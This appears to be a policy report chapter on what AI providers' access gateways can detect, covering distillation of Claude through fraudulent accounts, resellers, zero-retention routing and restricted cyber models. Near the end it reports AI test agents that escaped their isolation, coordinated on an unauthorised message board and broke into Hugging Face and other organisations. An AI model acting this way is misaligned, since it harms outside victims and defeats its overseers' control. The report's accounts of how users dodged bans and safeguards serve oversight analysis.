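A company can also learn about covert operations from the requests of a user it has refused to help. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI learned from these reports of what it considered a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) explains that the company then searched public sources and found online activity that matched some of the tactics in the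 reports.

Malicious users often have accounts with more than one AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that more and more of them appeared to combine several companies' models. One operation, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write instructions that seemed to be for other companies' video generators. In such a case OpenAI can see the instructions but not the finished video.

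Anthropic's 2026 cases are more alarming than OpenAI's 2025 cases. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods and had not gained new offensive abilities. In September 2026, Anthropic described a suspected Russian espionage group that had targeted more than 20 organisations and automated much of its work with AI. Models improved a great deal between the two reports, so part of the change is probably real. But the companies have different customers, and Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

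Criminals can also pose as an existing customer. Members of a hacking group stole an API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the gateway, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even a perfect identity check at sign-up would not have stopped them, because the key belonged to a genuine customer.

### The copying of Claude's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers commonly do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude.

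In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Investigators linked the accounts to the developers through network addresses, technical details of the requests and reports from other companies. They traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

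In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers, including the same three, and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran throughout the period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Daily average | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two groups |
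| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not all of these were attempts to copy Claude. Alibaba also used Claude for its own AI research. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, although they also saved some of these exchanges for training. Through the forwarded questions, Anthropic received data from people who had never dealt with it, including surveillance footage from a user it believes was linked to the Chinese military.

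The other two developers' methods show that a gateway operator may be able to count only a little of the copying. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could get Claude's answers without sending the questions itself. MiniMax ran a service that resold access to American models through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax.

Beijing and a Chinese industry expert have rejected the accusations. TechRadar quotes the Chinese Embassy in Washington as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not respond to questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls the claims an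 attempt to hold China back and points out that distillation is common. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but that does not settle the dispute, which is over whether these companies used fraudulent accounts to do it.

Anthropic has its own interests here. Music publishers are suing it for training Claude on their lyrics without a licence, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic defends the training as fair use. It has also asked Congress to penalise the Chinese developers and tighten their access to chips.

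Some evidence from outside Anthropic supports its account. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek had got round OpenAI's access restrictions too, Just Security reports. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's September list. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own data, so their accusation is weaker confirmation than an independent investigation would be. The claim that large-scale copying took place is still well supported, but Anthropic is the only source for the exact counts.

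### Why banning accounts did not stop Alibaba

In a letter to two senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic put Alibaba's campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The later total of 151 million covers May to July, so the two counts overlap. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell in May and early June, over 122 million must have come after 5 June, unless Anthropic later found earlier exchanges it had missed. The campaign therefore seems to have grown after Anthropic identified it. Anthropic says that when it banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another.

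The letter's figures also suggest why such accounts are hard to spot one at a time:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A busy programmer could easily make that many requests. Use varied widely between accounts, but the average shows that investigators need to look for links between accounts as well as heavy use. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them together, but it has to work out the connection again each time new accounts appear.

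Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic about stopping distillation, and the Alibaba figures support that view. But a gateway operator can also make copying less useful. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version, which makes its answers less valuable as training material but also withholds the full reasoning from honest customers.

Music Business Worldwide cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation. Anthropic says competition law makes this harder, the same problem Egan and Heim expected for compute providers.

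### Restricted access to the most dangerous abilities

Finding a flaw in software helps both those who want to repair it and those who want to exploit it, so it matters who is asking. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

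This is the strictest of the gateway checks and the closest to a port's power to refuse entry. A company can examine a few hundred applicants far more carefully than millions of ordinary users. But OpenAI itself assigned the danger level, wrote the conditions and decides who meets them.

Anthropic's experience is encouraging but weak evidence for restricting access to AI models. The company reported finding no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. It also found no malicious use of Mythos or of Fable, its most capable public model, in the cyber operations it investigated. The evidence is weak because fewer people can use Mythos and the report covers only what investigators detected.

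Strong safeguards on one model can also drive copying to other models. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then turned to another American company's leading model and used an older Claude model to grade the answers. Zhipu's staff chose these models expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker. How well an ability is protected therefore depends on the least careful company that offers it.

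Governments can also act through the company that runs an AI interface. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that the US Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable in June 2026 because it feared China would use them against American interests. Anthropic then disabled public access to both models worldwide while it sought clarification, though by September it again described Fable as generally available. Anthropic could cut off access quickly because the models had never left its control, whereas blacklisting Megaspeed left that company's chips in place.

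### When a cloud company resells the model

Customers can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic still trains the model and decides what it should refuse, but the cloud company holds the customer's account. According to Ansari, Amazon's Bedrock service identifies customers through Amazon's own login system, and Amazon provides the audit log. On Google's Vertex AI, detailed logs of requests to other developers' models go into the customer's own database.

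A developer that notices something suspicious on such a service will very likely need the cloud company's help to find out who is responsible. In the campaigns Anthropic described in February, resellers spread their traffic across Anthropic's gateway and other companies' clouds, so neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies could see all of it. Anthropic says it now shares technical warning signs with cloud companies.

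Independent resellers are a bigger obstacle because many of them deliberately hide their customers. Anthropic found one reseller's account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A know-your-customer (KYC) check on the account holder would have identified only the reseller, not the customer who spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

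### Requests that nobody keeps

OpenAI normally keeps records for detecting abuse for 30 days, according to Ansari, while Google's standard period is 90 days. Alibaba's first reported campaign lasted 45 days. An investigator who started on the last day with 30 days of records would have been missing those from the first two weeks.

Some customers have zero data retention terms, under which the operator stores none of their requests. Hospitals and law firms, for instance, have good reasons to want this. The operator may still screen a request when it arrives, but it cannot later compare it with others. Anthropic recognised the copying campaigns by making such comparisons.

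The chikungunya application came from a network that relied on this gap. The network served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell access, and it sent their requests through a service with zero data retention. Anthropic banned the accounts it found in May 2026. The operator regained access within days, and its users continued to reach Claude through partners that also had zero data retention.

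Storing requests for longer would help investigators, but it would also create a larger collection of private conversations that thieves could steal or governments could demand. A compromise would be to store requests only when they go to the most capable models or come from customers whose identity remains uncertain.

### Models that need no gateway

None of these checks apply to a model that people can run on their own machines. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the lag is similar for a dangerous ability, offering that ability only through a company's interface delays general access by about as long. That can be enough time to repair software or warn possible victims, but a specific ability may spread faster or more slowly than the average suggests.

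Goemans and colleagues expect that people who want to misuse AI may prefer an open-weight model to tricking a closed one, since extra inference can make up for some of the difference in quality. They may also combine models. The network behind the chikungunya application automatically sent a more permissive competitor the questions that Claude would refuse.

Copying can also shorten the lag. Anthropic argues that a developer that trains a model on Claude's answers gets some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards, and that publishing the model would put those abilities beyond anyone's control. It says its research found that copying can transfer dangerous abilities even if few of the collected answers concern them. This is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost any task, but Anthropic reports the conclusion without the data.

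### Which aims a gateway can serve

Gateway checks are best suited to limiting misuse, because an operator can refuse a request before any harm occurs, which no company further up the supply chain can do. Operators can also make it harder for a rival state to use American models, though the roughly 190 million exchanges show that a lot still gets through.

Companies that run AI interfaces detect other developers' training only by chance. Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying before MiniMax released the model it was training, and discovered that SenseTime had used Claude to start and monitor training runs. Anthropic learned this because both companies relied on Claude. A developer that trained a very large model without using an American assistant would leave no trace in American providers' logs.

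A gateway is even worse for checking whether a developer follows safety rules, because the developer usually runs it. It also records only customers' requests, and some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no customers.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

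Identity checks and country restrictions could not have prevented this, because OpenAI itself was the user. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests that went back to April. To catch such incidents early, someone has to monitor the developer's internal systems as closely as its customers' requests. Where the developer also owns the data centre, there is no outside compute provider to do this.
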